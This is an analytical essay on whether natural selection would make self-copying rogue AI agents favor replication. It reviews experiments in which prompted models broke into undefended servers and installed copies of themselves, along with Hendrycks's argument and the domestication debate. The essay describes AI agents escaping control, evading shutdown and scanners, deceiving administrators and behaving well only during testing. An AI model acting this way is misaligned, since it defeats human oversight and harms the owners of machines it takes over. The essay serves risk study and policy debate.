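# Natural Selection and the Goals of Self-Copying AI Agents

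## Self-copying AI agents and the conditions for natural selection

Natural selection is the process by which a heritable trait becomes more common in a population because individuals with it leave more offspring than those without it. Charles Darwin proposed it to explain how species change, but the theory does not refer to genes, cells or bodies, and some researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have applied it to AI agents that copy themselves. AI agents are systems built around a language model that carry out long tasks by running commands, writing code and using the internet. If self-copying agents escaped human control and multiplied, those that prioritized copying and gathering resources would leave more copies than the rest, and these goals might displace the ones the first agents had.

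That prediction combines a decades-old claim about evolution with a claim about technology. The technology changed a good deal in 2026, when researchers first got language models to break into other machines and install working copies of themselves there.

### Rogue agents, copies and goals

A *rogue AI agent* is an AI system that runs, obtains resources and acts outside the control of its developer or any lawful operator. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) objects to the word "rogue" as an anthropomorphism that suits headlines and obscures the real issues. The definition here does not imply rebellion or malice, so it includes an agent that a careless user started and could no longer stop.

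*Self-copying* means setting up a working copy of oneself on additional hardware. The copy includes the model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine its responses), the harness (the software through which the model runs commands and keeps files), and the instructions it works from. The copy must be running, so a file of weights sitting unused on a disk does not count. The Alignment Forum essay *personality self replicators* points out that small text files of around 50 kilobytes define agents built on frameworks such as OpenClaw. Such an agent might copy itself in a looser sense by copying only its text files, if it could find a model to run them on. Whether its copies are "the same agent" depends on how much of its behavior comes from the text and how much from the model.

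An agent and all the copies descended from it form a *lineage*. A *variant* is a copy that differs from its parent in a way its own copies inherit. The difference may be in the weights, or in a line of the instructions if that line is copied too.

An agent's goals are the outcomes it consistently works toward. A *final goal* is one it pursues for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is one it pursues because it serves another goal. For an agent whose final goal is to prove theorems, obtaining computing time is an instrumental goal, and so is setting up a second copy to work on other theorems in parallel. A goal of either kind is *replication-favoring* if it leads an agent to put more into copying itself and acquiring resources than its rivals do. An agent that copies itself to prove theorems could therefore behave for a long time like one whose final goal is to copy itself.

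### Lewontin's three conditions

In a 1970 article, "The Units of Selection", the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin stated three conditions for a population to evolve by natural selection. Its members must vary in their traits, those traits must affect how much they survive and reproduce, and the differences must pass at least partly from parent to offspring. Lewontin framed the conditions broadly so that they would cover molecules, cells and groups as well as organisms, and they also cover software.

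A toy population shows the conditions at work. Take 1,000 theorem-proving agents, of which 990 are of type A and 10 of type B. Type A spends nearly all its computing time on theorems and copies itself occasionally, so that its numbers grow by half in each round. Type B spends more of its time finding hardware and doubles in each round. Copies are always of their parent's type. The ratio of B to A starts at 10 to 990 and grows by a factor of 2 ÷ 1.5, or four thirds, every round:

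ratio after n rounds = (10 ÷ 990) × (4/3)ⁿ

Type B makes up about 9% of the population after eight rounds, half after sixteen and 99% after thirty-two. Type A also grows throughout, but more slowly. The expected proportions are nearly the same if there are only 1,000 machines and agents are removed at random at the end of each round to keep the total fixed.

Natural selection stops if any one of the conditions is missing. If every agent is type A, the population grows but its makeup stays the same. If both types grow by half each round, type B's share changes only by chance. If copies don't inherit whatever made their parents successful at copying, that success has no lasting effect on the population. Suppose a copying fault makes one in every hundred new agents type B, regardless of its parent's type. Type B agents still make more copies than type A agents, but 99% of those copies are type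 A, so type B's share stays at about 1%.

This arithmetic holds whether or not an agent wants to reproduce. Type B has the same final goal as type A, which is to prove theorems. Its extra copies might come from a calculation that more hardware yields more theorems, from a human's instruction, or from a faulty script that repeats an installation after it has already worked. If copies inherit the cause, the type spreads at the same rate in each case. Bacteria likewise evolve resistance to antibiotics without aiming at anything. So even if an AI model has no drive to multiply, selection can still act on a population of its copies. The lack of that drive might well prevent such a population from arising, though, since something has to produce the first copies.

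### What AI agents could do by late 2026

In 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues introduced RepliBench, an early systematic attempt to measure the abilities an AI model needs to replicate autonomously. Its tests cover obtaining resources, getting hold of the model's weights, installing them on new hardware, and persisting there for long periods. The researchers judged that the five leading models they tested posed no credible threat of self-replication, though the models succeeded at many of the components and were improving quickly. RepliBench scored the components separately, so its results do not show whether a model could carry out the whole sequence.

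In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (May 2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research instructed models to break into a deliberately vulnerable server and set up a working language-model agent on it. They counted a run as a success if the newly installed model answered queries. The headline success rates exclude runs in which the model refused the task, which matters a good deal for GPT-5.4.

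| Model directing the attempt | Weights it copied | Success, refusals excluded | Success, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (72%) |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | its own | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | its own | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B | its own | 4 of 31 (13%) | 4 of 31 (13%) |

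The second column is the important one for natural selection. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 run on their developers' servers and have no access to their own weights, so the researchers gave them the weights of Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model that anyone may download, to install. An agent running on Opus 4.6 succeeded four times in five, but it installed a Qwen agent, which would succeed at the same task about one time in five. These runs show that AI agents can install other agents on other people's machines, but the installed agent did not inherit what makes Opus 4.6 skilled, so the runs lack the inheritance that Lewontin's conditions require.

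In the Qwen runs, each successful agent transferred its own weights and harness, and the copies could go on to make copies. In one demonstration, the researchers gave a single prompt to Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada. It broke into a server in the United States, installed itself and passed on the original prompt. That copy did the same to a server in Finland, and the next copy to one in India. The sequence took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human intervention, and the researchers ended it there although the last copy still worked. Chains usually went less smoothly. In a separate series with Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate excluding refusals fell from 19% at the first step to 9% at the second and 6% at the third, though the target also changed at each step.

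Several features of the study limit what it implies about the outside world. The prompt told the agents to copy themselves and named the target, so the experiment measured whether they could do it, not whether they would try unprompted. A few earlier experiments had observed models trying unprompted under particular pressures. Each server had one simple weakness and no defenses, and real targets would also need graphics processors powerful enough to run the model. Air and colleagues think that finding such servers is probably the main bottleneck. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Watkins, one of several skeptical security experts, added that replicating a full language model is nothing like sending a small worm across a network, and that something as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos model could not feasibly do it at present. This objection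 applies most to the largest models, whereas Qwen3.6-27B runs on a single data-center processor that rents for a dollar or two an hour. The low success rates also offer little reassurance, because success on this task rose from 6% to 81% across three releases of Claude Opus in nine months.

### The dispute over Anthropic's experiment

A second study, which Anthropic published on 12 October 2026, addressed the hardware problem. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) asked whether models could spread across cheap household devices. They concluded that small models "may be months away" from being able to, with the number of infected devices doubling over a period of days.

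The researchers tested the steps separately. A model with 9 billion parameters (individual weights) got a language model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. The researchers also split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*. The split model ran at 0.39 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, or perhaps a thousand words an hour.

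In the third experiment, which drew the most attention, Zhou and Freeman set up eight cloud machines to imitate Android devices, cut them off from the internet, and had models try to spread from one to the others. GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only open-weight model to complete every step, and it reached all eight machines in 4 of 5 trials. Smaller models completed individual steps but not the full sequence. If small models keep improving at their past rate, Zhou and Freeman expect one to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, though they call this estimate rough.

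Critics replied within a day that this was not self-replication. Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system and runs the software company CIQ, wrote that the experiment was "engineered to succeed". He pointed out that the researchers' own software launched the AI programs, which had explicit orders to spread, and that the target machines required no login. According to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Brandon Vigliarolo of The Register raised similar objections, while Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School took the post as a reminder to watch for capability thresholds. Zhou and Freeman had disclosed that the machines were open, and described the result as an upper bound on real-world success.

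Some of Kurtzer's objections are stronger than others. The programs were ordered to spread, which weakens any claim that models want to multiply, but a lineage that began with an order could still evolve if each copy passed the order on. The missing login matters more to the practical threat, because breaking in is a large part of the work. The strongest objection to the word "self-replication" is that the emulated devices were too small to hold GLM-5.2, as Zhou and Freeman also reported, so the model directing the copying ran on a separate server throughout. It installed a model with 8 billion parameters, according to *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn). GLM-5.2 thus left no copies of itself, and models of the size it installed could not yet complete the cycle. Switching off the directing server would presumably have ended the spread, whereas Zhou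 and Freeman warn of a replicator with no central point to shut off. By the definition of self-copying above, the critics are right about this experiment. The Qwen agents in the Palisade study came closer to meeting that definition, but on much more expensive hardware.

One minor finding in Anthropic's work bears directly on inheritance. Nolan reports that when small models left notes for later copies, success at the setup task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones, without any need to change the weights. A lineage could accumulate useful information in a text file, and two lineages with different notes could differ in how well they copied themselves. That would supply both variation and inheritance. The finding shows improvement along a line of copies, but selection would also require lineages with better notes to crowd out lineages with worse ones.

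As of early December 2026, no self-sustaining population of rogue AI agents is known to exist. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) separates incidents that have occurred from those that people fear. AI agents have broken into outside systems and out of the environments meant to contain them. Sourbut's main example is the widely reported attack by a swarm of agents on Hugging Face, a site that hosts open-weight models. Full escape was still hypothetical when Sourbut wrote in October. This difference matters in practice because an agent can leave its test environment while its weights still run on its developer's machines, where the developer can turn it off.

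## The argument that goals favoring replication will dominate

Samuel Butler applied Darwin's theory to machines within four years of its publication. His letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, printed in The Press of Christchurch, New Zealand, in June 1863, proposed that usefulness to people acts on machines as natural selection acts on plants and animals. Butler predicted that machines would eventually hold "the real supremacy over the world" and urged readers, perhaps not in earnest, to destroy them all. But he acknowledged that machines could not reproduce without human help, so people still decided which of them had successors.

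Computers removed part of that obstacle. Farmer and Belin (1990), in *Artificial Life*, predicted that any medium able to hold large amounts of information would come to contain patterns that spread by taking over its resources. They gave computer viruses as an early example. Those viruses evolved mainly because programmers rewrote them, since a random change to the code nearly always broke it. Farmer and Belin expected later programs to redesign their own offspring deliberately, which would make evolution extremely fast. They also wrote that humans would shape the "innate drives" of artificial organisms, at least at first. The argument about rogue AI agents concerns what would happen to those drives afterwards.

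### Six premises and what would make them false

1. Agents copy themselves. This would be false if every new copy needed a person to set it up. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* makes this the decisive point: computers cannot evolve to succeed humans unless they learn to replicate completely without human intervention. The Palisade experiment showed agents doing so on undefended servers, under orders. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, considered in its 2024 "rogue replication" threat model whether such agents could also pay for computing power and avoid shutdown.

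2. Copies sometimes differ from their parents in their goals. Computers copy files exactly, so this would be false if agents only ever duplicated their weights and instructions. Differences could arise if an agent retrained a copy, edited its instructions, or installed another model because its own did not fit the available hardware. Many such changes would affect only skill or wording, and the argument needs some that lead an agent to put more into copying.

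3. Later copies inherit the difference. An agent might take up a new goal in the course of a long task and then start its copies from the original files. The new goal would end with that agent.

4. Goals affect how much an agent copies. This would be false if agents with different final goals all saw that more copies would serve them, and copied equally (a case of what researchers call instrumental convergence). It would also fail in practice if luck in finding poorly defended machines swamped any difference in motivation.

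5. Resources are limited. Replication-favoring agents can become the majority without this premise: in the toy population described earlier, type B reached 99% while type A's numbers were still growing. Scarcity turns a falling share into falling numbers, and so allows one type to displace another. The premise would be false if hardware became available faster than agents could occupy it. It would also have little force if the types lived on different hardware, so that one could expand at no cost to the other.

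6. The process runs long enough. Humans might shut the agents down after a few generations, or one lineage might occupy most of the hardware and suppress variants before selection had much effect. How many generations a takeover needs depends on how large the differences in copying are.

### Copying, wanting copies, and wanting them for their own sake

If all six premises hold, the weakest conclusion is that copying behavior becomes common. A stronger conclusion is that agents come to have copying as a goal because it serves their other goals. The strongest is that copying becomes a final goal and replaces whatever final goals the first agents had.

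The premises directly support the weakest conclusion. In the Substack essay *Darwin's LLMs*, bturtel applies this conclusion to escaped AIs and adds that wanting "has nothing to do with it". As with the theorem-proving agents described earlier, selection acts on what agents do, whatever their reasons. If two agents copy themselves equally often, selection therefore cannot favor one that values copies for their own sake over one that wants them as research helpers.

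The step from copying to wanting copies requires a reason why motivated copying works better than copying by rote. One plausible reason is that a fixed script stops working when a hosting company closes the account it uses, whereas an agent that wants more copies can look for another host. In a changing environment, selection would probably favor agents with some goal that more copies would advance.

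But the agent that wants research helpers will also look for another host. The strongest conclusion therefore needs the further premise that agents wanting copies for their own sake leave more copies than agents wanting them as a means to another goal.

### The paperclip agent

A standard example in writing on AI risk is an agent whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Anthony Berglas used it in *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, a forum post arguing against Nick Bostrom's thesis that an agent's intelligence does not determine its goals. Berglas imagined several superintelligent paperclip makers, free of human control, one of which loses its goal through an error and then aims only to exist. Without "the overhead of producing useless paper clips", it would eventually displace the others. Berglas compared an initial goal to a pencil balanced on its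 point, which stays up for a while but never rights itself after it falls.

The strength of this argument depends on the size of the overhead. Suppose an agent that uses all its resources for copying doubles its numbers each round, while a paperclip agent uses a little of its resources to make paperclips and grows by a factor of 1.98. A single pure copier among 999 paperclip agents would have as many descendants as all of them together after about 690 rounds. With no overhead, it would never gain on them.

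A patient paperclip agent might have no overhead for a long time. While free hardware remains, making another copy may eventually yield more paperclips than using the same resources to make paperclips now, so the agent puts everything into copying, as the pure copier does. A commenter under Berglas's post argued that a paperclip agent that valued a paperclip today above one tomorrow would lose to agents that could wait, but that a patient paperclip agent would tend to beat an impatient one that wanted only power. This kind of selection favors patience, and patient agents can still have paperclips as their final goal.

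The two agents are more likely to behave differently once the hardware runs out. The paperclip agent then has a reason to start production, but any resources it uses for wire are unavailable for defending its machines against rivals. It could postpone production again for as long as rivals remained. If it postponed forever, it would never make a paperclip and would behave exactly like the pure copier. People would face the same problem from such a population either way, but the strongest conclusion would still be false, because the agent would have kept its original final goal.

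Another commenter replied that the original agent would guard its goal and destroy competitors while they were young, because doing so would produce more paperclips. This would stop the variant before it had many descendants. Berglas's example assumes that the paperclip makers leave the variant alone.

There is some reason to think that selection favors agents that value copying themselves for its own sake. An agent that wants copies only as a means to another goal must work out each time whether copying serves that goal, and it will sometimes wrongly conclude that it does not. An agent that values copies directly does not need this step. But biological evolution offers little evidence that selection usually produces such agents. All humans descend from successful reproducers, yet few have the spread of their genes as a final goal, and many use contraception. Selection left them with desires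 that used to result in offspring, such as the desire for sex.

Van Hateren (2015), in *How the symbol grounding of living organisms can be realized in artificial agents*, describes evolving agents that drop one sub-goal for another whenever the switch raises their rate of reproduction. Their overall goal remains fast reproduction. But van Hateren builds that goal into the theory of such agents, so the theory doesn't show that selection would produce it in an agent that began with a different goal.

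### Hendrycks on competition and selfishness

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety gives the most detailed version of the evolutionary case in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argues that evolution by natural selection tends to produce selfish behavior, and that natural selection may be a dominant force in AI development because competition among companies and militaries will weaken human safety measures. If both claims are true, the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish.

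Hendrycks calls an agent selfish if it acts in ways that spread its own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. An AI that automates a task and leaves people jobless counts as selfish even if it has no concept of humans. Under this broad definition, the first claim, that natural selection favors selfish agents, is close to a truism, because selection favors whatever spreads. The claim that the traits that spread will be bad for people does need evidence.

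Hendrycks gives several reasons to expect goals that favor replication to dominate. Companies will hand more decisions to AIs because otherwise they will lose to rivals that do. Some companies will also loosen the rules their AIs follow. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, and will do better when those extra options are useful. An AI that is inconvenient to switch off will outlast one that is easy to switch off. AIs that behave well during testing and badly afterwards will escape removal.

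Evolution has also produced altruism, but Hendrycks argues that the usual sources of altruism would not protect humans. Reciprocity requires each side to have something to offer, and humans would have little to offer far more capable AIs. Kin selection, in which organisms help relatives that carry the same genes, would lead AIs to favor other AIs. Competition between groups would do the same, unless humans made a group of AIs more effective. Moral reasoning would help only if it can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans, and AIs choose to act on them.

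Hendrycks comes closest to the strongest conclusion in a short passage on what he calls *fitness convergence*. AIs that can modify their own code could make fitness their goal, and those that did not would lose out, because "valuing anything other than fitness would be self-destructive". On this view, a paperclip maximizer would not be very fit among AIs without such obsessions. A comment on Hendrycks's paper, *AI and Evolution*, raises the similar possibility that AIs devoting all their resources to copying would outcompete AIs that spend some on human welfare.

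Both assume that an agent with other final goals will copy itself less, but a patient agent may be able to avoid this by putting off those goals until later. Fitness convergence has a second difficulty. An agent that values paperclips would judge a proposed edit to its goals by whether it led to more paperclips, and a successor that cared only about fitness would be a poor way to get them. Such edits would have to come from mistakes, from agents that did not mind changing their goals, or from an agent convinced that it would otherwise be destroyed and that its successor would still make some paperclips.

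Hendrycks proposes remedies at three levels and doesn't expect any of them to be enough alone. The first is to give AIs better training objectives, such as simulating a parliament of delegates for different moral theories and following its votes. The second is to add internal safeguards, including an "artificial conscience" that blocks harmful actions and tools that inspect an AI's internals for deception. The third is institutional and includes regulation and an "AI Leviathan", a coalition of AIs and humans that restrains any agent trying to dominate the rest. Hendrycks also advises against giving AIs rights for the next several decades and urges companies and nations to cooperate to remove the competitive pressure. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich dispute the comparison with wild evolution, arguing that the way humans breed AIs is more like the way they breed domestic animals.

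### From products to rogue agents

The AIs in Hendrycks's account are mostly products, which spread because customers adopt them or competitors imitate them. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) restates the argument, and there too competition between developers determines which characteristics become common. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's 2026 paper *Evolvable AI* calls this kind of evolution a "breeder" scenario, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction. Rogue agents belong in the paper's "ecosystem" scenario, where selection arises from an open environment. Hendrycks sees little use in separating artificial from natural selection, because competition already dictates what people select. That may be true of a company racing to match its rivals, but someone at the company still installs each new system and could decline to, whereas nobody has that role in a rogue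 population.

Some steps of the argument hold in both settings. Lewontin's conditions do not depend on who makes the copies, and selfish behavior does not require selfish intent. The point about loose rules also holds, since a rogue agent willing to steal computing time has options that a scrupulous one lacks. But theft could expose the agent. bturtel expects selection among escaped AIs to favor stealth, and a stealthy agent may have to make fewer copies than it could.

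Other steps in the argument need new support when it is applied to rogue agents. A market contains many AIs adapted to different jobs, but a rogue population descended from one escaped model would begin with nearly uniform goals, so any variety would have to arise during copying. Fitness would also have a different source. AI products spread when people adopt them because they are useful or seem so. Usefulness would help a rogue agent spread only if someone paid for its work, and the agent would have to rent, find or break into every machine it ran on.

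*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) models AIs that design their successors while humans decide which of them to run, so humans control fitness but not the range of designs. With rogue agents, humans would lose that direct control, though they could still lower the agents' fitness by securing machines and closing accounts. The model also allows a single redesign to change an AI drastically. Evolution then moves one way along an endlessly branching tree, and there is no reason to expect the population to settle into a fixed mix of types. If rogue agents redesigned their copies this freely, perhaps no single set of goals would dominate for long, even if every successful set favored replication.

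Hendrycks's treatment of altruism only partly applies to self-copying agents. It explains why AIs might disregard humans, but it also predicts that similar AIs will cooperate with one another, and copies in a single lineage are about as similar as agents can be. If the copies cooperated closely enough, they might hold back a variant that took more than its share.

Most of the remedies would have to work before agents escape. Training objectives, artificial consciences and inspection depend on a developer who can still alter the system, and Hendrycks concedes that it is often too late to select for traits once agents are released. A coalition of humans and other AIs could still act against escaped agents. Müller and colleagues' main safeguard would apply from the start. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they recommend that humans keep "absolute and complete" centralized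 control over AI reproduction, which would prevent agents from copying themselves on their own initiative.

Boudry agreed with them that uncontrolled AI evolution would be a serious threat, but thought they had overstated how close it was. Their *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026) invoked the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage.

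## When a population of AI agents counts as Darwinian

Lewontin's three conditions identify populations that can evolve by natural selection, but they do not distinguish a population that might evolve wings from one that will hardly change. The cells of a worker ant meet all three conditions: mutations make the cells differ, daughter cells resemble their parents, and some mutations affect how often a cell divides. Yet these cells could evolve into very little else. Kim Sterelny gives this example in a set of reviews by Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues (2011) of Peter Godfrey-Smith's *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), a book on this problem.

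The philosopher of biology Godfrey-Smith uses the term "Darwinian population" for any collection of things that can evolve by natural selection. His *minimal* concept requires only heritable variation that affects reproduction, so it covers the ant's cells. A *paradigm* Darwinian population also has properties that allow selection to produce complex new adaptations, as it has in animals and plants. A *marginal* case has the required features only partly or in an unusual form. Empires, for example, grow at different rates but do not clearly reproduce. These categories have no sharp boundaries, and a population can move between them over time.

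### Five properties that come in degrees

Godfrey-Smith places populations along several scales, five of which matter most here. Fidelity of inheritance (H) is how closely offspring resemble their parents. If H is very low, copying mistakes destroy useful changes faster than selection can accumulate them. Abundance of variation (V) is how much the members of a population differ.

Software is easy to copy with high fidelity, so variation is scarce. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, cite a mutation rate in animal and plant cells of at most about one per 10 billion base pairs copied. At one error per 10 billion bits, copying a 27-billion-parameter model stored at 16 bits per parameter would introduce about 43 errors, and a routine checksum would catch them. New goals would therefore probably come from the other sources described earlier, such as retraining, rather than from random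 copying errors.

The next two properties determine whether selection can act consistently. Dependence on intrinsic traits (S) is the extent to which differences in reproduction come from what individuals are like. Richard Burian's review of *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2010) gives the example of twins, one of whom is killed by lightning while the other has many children, a difference unrelated to their intrinsic traits. Where S is low, which types become common depends on luck. Smoothness of the fitness landscape (C) is high if small changes in a trait usually cause small changes in reproductive success. Where C is low, a slight change may be disastrous, and a population can get stuck with a mediocre design because every path to a better one passes through worse ones.

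Competition (α) is the extent to which one member's reproduction reduces another's. *Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations* (2022) defends Godfrey-Smith's view that competition is a core attribute of paradigm populations. Competition would be close to zero among rogue agents with plenty of free hardware, but if every usable machine already ran an agent, each new copy would displace an old one. Godfrey-Smith has three more scales, which mainly describe how far a collective such as a body or a colony has become a single reproducing unit.

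The scores below apply the five scales to AI. They are judgments, not measurements, and those marked "guess" have very little evidence behind them.

| | Commercial models chosen by developers | Freely modified open-weight models | Rogue agents copying themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity of inheritance (H) | Medium | High | High for weights; for goals, a guess |
| Abundance of variation (V) | Medium | High | Low at first; later, a guess |
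| Competition (α) | High | Low to medium (guess) | Low while hardware is free, high afterwards |
| Smoothness (C) | Medium (guess) | Fairly high (guess) | Unknown |
| Dependence on intrinsic traits (S) | Medium | Medium (guess) | Low to medium (guess) |

A commercial model "reproduces" when its developer builds a successor. The developer may reuse data, code and methods but train new weights, and it also borrows from rivals. Boudry and Friederich call this borrowing horizontal transmission. It mixes the lines of descent, and they think selection weakens as improvements spread freely across lineages. Competition for customers is intense, but sales depend on price and the company's reach as well as on the model's own qualities.

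Open-weight models look more like organisms in that a lightly retrained version keeps most of its parent's weights, and thousands of people can make such versions. But downloading a model doesn't stop anyone else from downloading it, so the models compete mainly for attention and for the limited hardware that users own.

Rogue agents would probably begin with almost no variation, and a thousand identical copies would not meet even the minimal concept of a Darwinian population. In the experiments described earlier, different Qwen models copied themselves at different rates, and notes left by earlier copies helped later ones install a model, which suggests that differences could affect copying once they appeared. But the agents in those tests were given target machines, which removed most of the luck in finding somewhere to run. Outside a test, a poor copier on an unmonitored machine might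 leave more descendants than a good one whose first host shut down the next day. The smoothness score is unknown because a one-word change to an agent's instructions might have no effect, double its copying rate or stop it from copying.

An escaped population could therefore start out barely Darwinian and become more so as variants accumulated and the available hardware filled up. But even a high score on all five scales would not be enough to predict what its members would become like. For example, pedigree dogs would score high on most of the scales, and most dogs are not dangerous to their owners.

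### Domestication and ferality

Dogs vary in temperament, partly inherit it from their parents, and differ in how many puppies they have, so dog breeding satisfies Lewontin's conditions. Breeders have often killed dogs that attacked people, or kept them from reproducing, and many breeds are meek as a result. Boudry and Friederich conclude that selection favors selfishness when it is *blind*, meaning that no intelligent agent chooses who reproduces. They argue that Hendrycks starts from a definition of natural selection that includes breeding and then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection.

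They regard today's AI systems as domesticated, because humans decide which ones to develop and release. Control of reproduction has defined domestication since the nineteenth century, according to *The concepts of "domestication" and "artificial selection"*, a study of Darwin's use of these terms. Domestication does not guarantee safety. Some breeders wanted aggressive dogs, and AI systems that an army selected for lethality would also be domesticated.

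Boudry and Friederich accept that an AI that was already somewhat selfish might recognize what its developers wanted and hide its motives, but they reply that this objection assumes the selfishness it is meant to explain. For evolution to produce that selfishness, slightly more selfish systems would have to pass inspection in each generation without developers noticing and correcting the trend. They add that market competition need not make selection blind. Airliners and nuclear reactors became safer in competitive industries because customers and regulators demanded it. They concede that AI will be harder to regulate, since it has many more uses and its developers understand its workings less well.

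This reassurance does not cover rogue agents, and Boudry and Friederich do not claim that it does. An AI system that copied itself without human supervision would have gone *feral*, like an escaped animal that chooses its own mates. They write that if such systems competed for computing time and money, this "could pose a grave danger to human societies." So the best-known critics of the evolutionary argument largely agree with it on the central question about self-copying agents.

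They do doubt that feral AI systems would have to evolve blindly. Highly intelligent agents might plan their own evolution, deciding which features to keep and which to remove. Godfrey-Smith's work on imitation gives this idea some support. Abrantes explains in *Culture and Transitions in Individuality* that if people copy whichever neighbor is doing best, a behavior can spread through a group much as an organism does, because each instance has a parent. If people instead work out the best response for themselves, the behavior no longer descends from anyone else's and the process stops being Darwinian. An agent that designed every successor from scratch would break the line of inheritance in a similar way.

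But planning would probably not break it completely. An agent planning its successor would presumably try to preserve its own goals, which would then be heritable even if everything else changed. Planning by one lineage also wouldn't control what other lineages did. Even if several lineages designed their copies carefully, those whose copies multiplied faster would still become more common. Blind selection between lineages would end only if one of them, or a coalition, controlled the reproduction of all the rest.

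### Imperfect containment

In an April 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Müller and colleagues discuss "evolvable AI", systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve. They distinguish breeder scenarios from ecosystem scenarios, which is nearly the same as the distinction between domestication and ferality. They think such systems could be dangerous without human-level intelligence. The rabies virus, for example, manipulates the mammals it infects, as the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research notes in its account of the paper, *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*.

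Their most important argument about rogue agents is that any imperfect method of removing them selects for the ability to evade it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose that ten of 10,000 rogue copies happen to store their files in a way that a security scanner misses. The scanner removes 99% of the ordinary copies and none of the hidden ones. About 100 ordinary copies and ten hidden ones remain, so the hidden type has gone from 0.1% of the population to about 9%. If both types then grow back at the same rate, a second identical scan leaves about ten hidden copies for every ordinary one.

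The scans still did some good, since the first one cut the population by almost 99%. They led to resistance only because the copies had heritable differences. If all 10,000 had stored their files in the same detectable way, the survivors would have been lucky, and the next scan would have worked just as well. Removing agents before they have had time to diversify is therefore much more useful than removing the same number later, and removing all of them at once would leave none to evolve.

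### Many breeders or none

Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* is a long response to the PNAS paper. In *What Does AI Want?*, he says he condensed that essay into a letter to the journal, "Domesticated, not feral", to which Müller and colleagues replied in July.

Müller and colleagues, in passages that Boudry quotes, object that the domestication argument presumes central control, which open-weight models lack. Users, hobbyists and competitors all shape which open models spread, and the result looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology". A company may select for docility, but platforms may then select for engagement and criminals for offensive ability. Boudry replies that selection by many people with different preferences is still breeding. Thousands of farmers produced medieval crop varieties without a central plan. Diverse preferences should also pull AI systems in different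 directions, as they did with dogs, instead of favoring one selfish type. If criminals breed harmful AI, the harm comes from human intentions, not blind evolution.

Boudry is right about who does the selecting, but this proves less than he suggests, because deliberate selection can also produce the skills a rogue agent would need. Suppose criminals repeatedly choose the models that are best at breaking into servers and avoiding detection. If one of those models escaped, its lineage would start with abilities that blind selection might otherwise have taken many generations to produce.

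### Traits that affect control

Müller and colleagues also question how far the comparison with farm animals goes. Farmers bred for milk, fur and larger ears of corn, which did not make the animals or plants harder to control. But AI developers select for cognitive ability, which erodes the main advantage that lets humans control other species.

Boudry offers chess computers as a counterexample. For decades, programmers have selected chess programs for greater ability, and the programs now beat every grandmaster but are no harder to control than before. He thinks a desire for dominance must come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

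The chess example supports the claim that ability does not create motivation. It is weaker evidence that a more capable system stays under human control, because a chess program can only choose chess moves. An agent that can run commands and rent servers could do more outside human control as it became more capable, even if breeding gave it no wish to escape. A user could also give it a motive by telling it to spread.

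In their July reply, Müller and colleagues add that breeders will have to judge complex AI systems by their observed behavior (what they call "phenotypic" evaluation) and so may miss rare catastrophic failures. A fault that appears once in a million runs has about a 1% chance of showing up in 10,000 tests, but it would appear about ten times a day in a model run ten million times daily. Boudry accepts the point but considers the problem familiar, because dog breeders also worked for millennia without understanding genes. However, unlike a single vicious puppy, a faulty model may be running on thousands of machines before anyone sees the fault.

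They also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues hold that deception gives AI systems leverage over people whether it evolved or emerged in training. Boudry thinks current models only appear to deceive, by continuing the kinds of stories found in their training text. For him, deception in the biological sense requires a beneficiary whose future numbers depend on it, and a deployed model's success at deceiving someone does not affect how many copies of it exist. That may be true of most commercial models, but it would not be true of self-copying agents, because an agent that fooled a system administrator would stay running and leave more copies. By Boudry's criterion, deception could therefore evolve in a feral population, even if no current model deceives in his sense.

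### How near the ecosystem scenario is

The original paper presents the Darwin Gödel Machine as a step towards open-ended evolution. This research system picks an agent from an archive, has a language model write a modified version and tests the result. Boudry points out that the tests are standard coding benchmarks set by people, so people still determine which agents produce offspring. He contrasts the system with Tierra, a computer world in which programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time, although its designers kept the programs safely confined.

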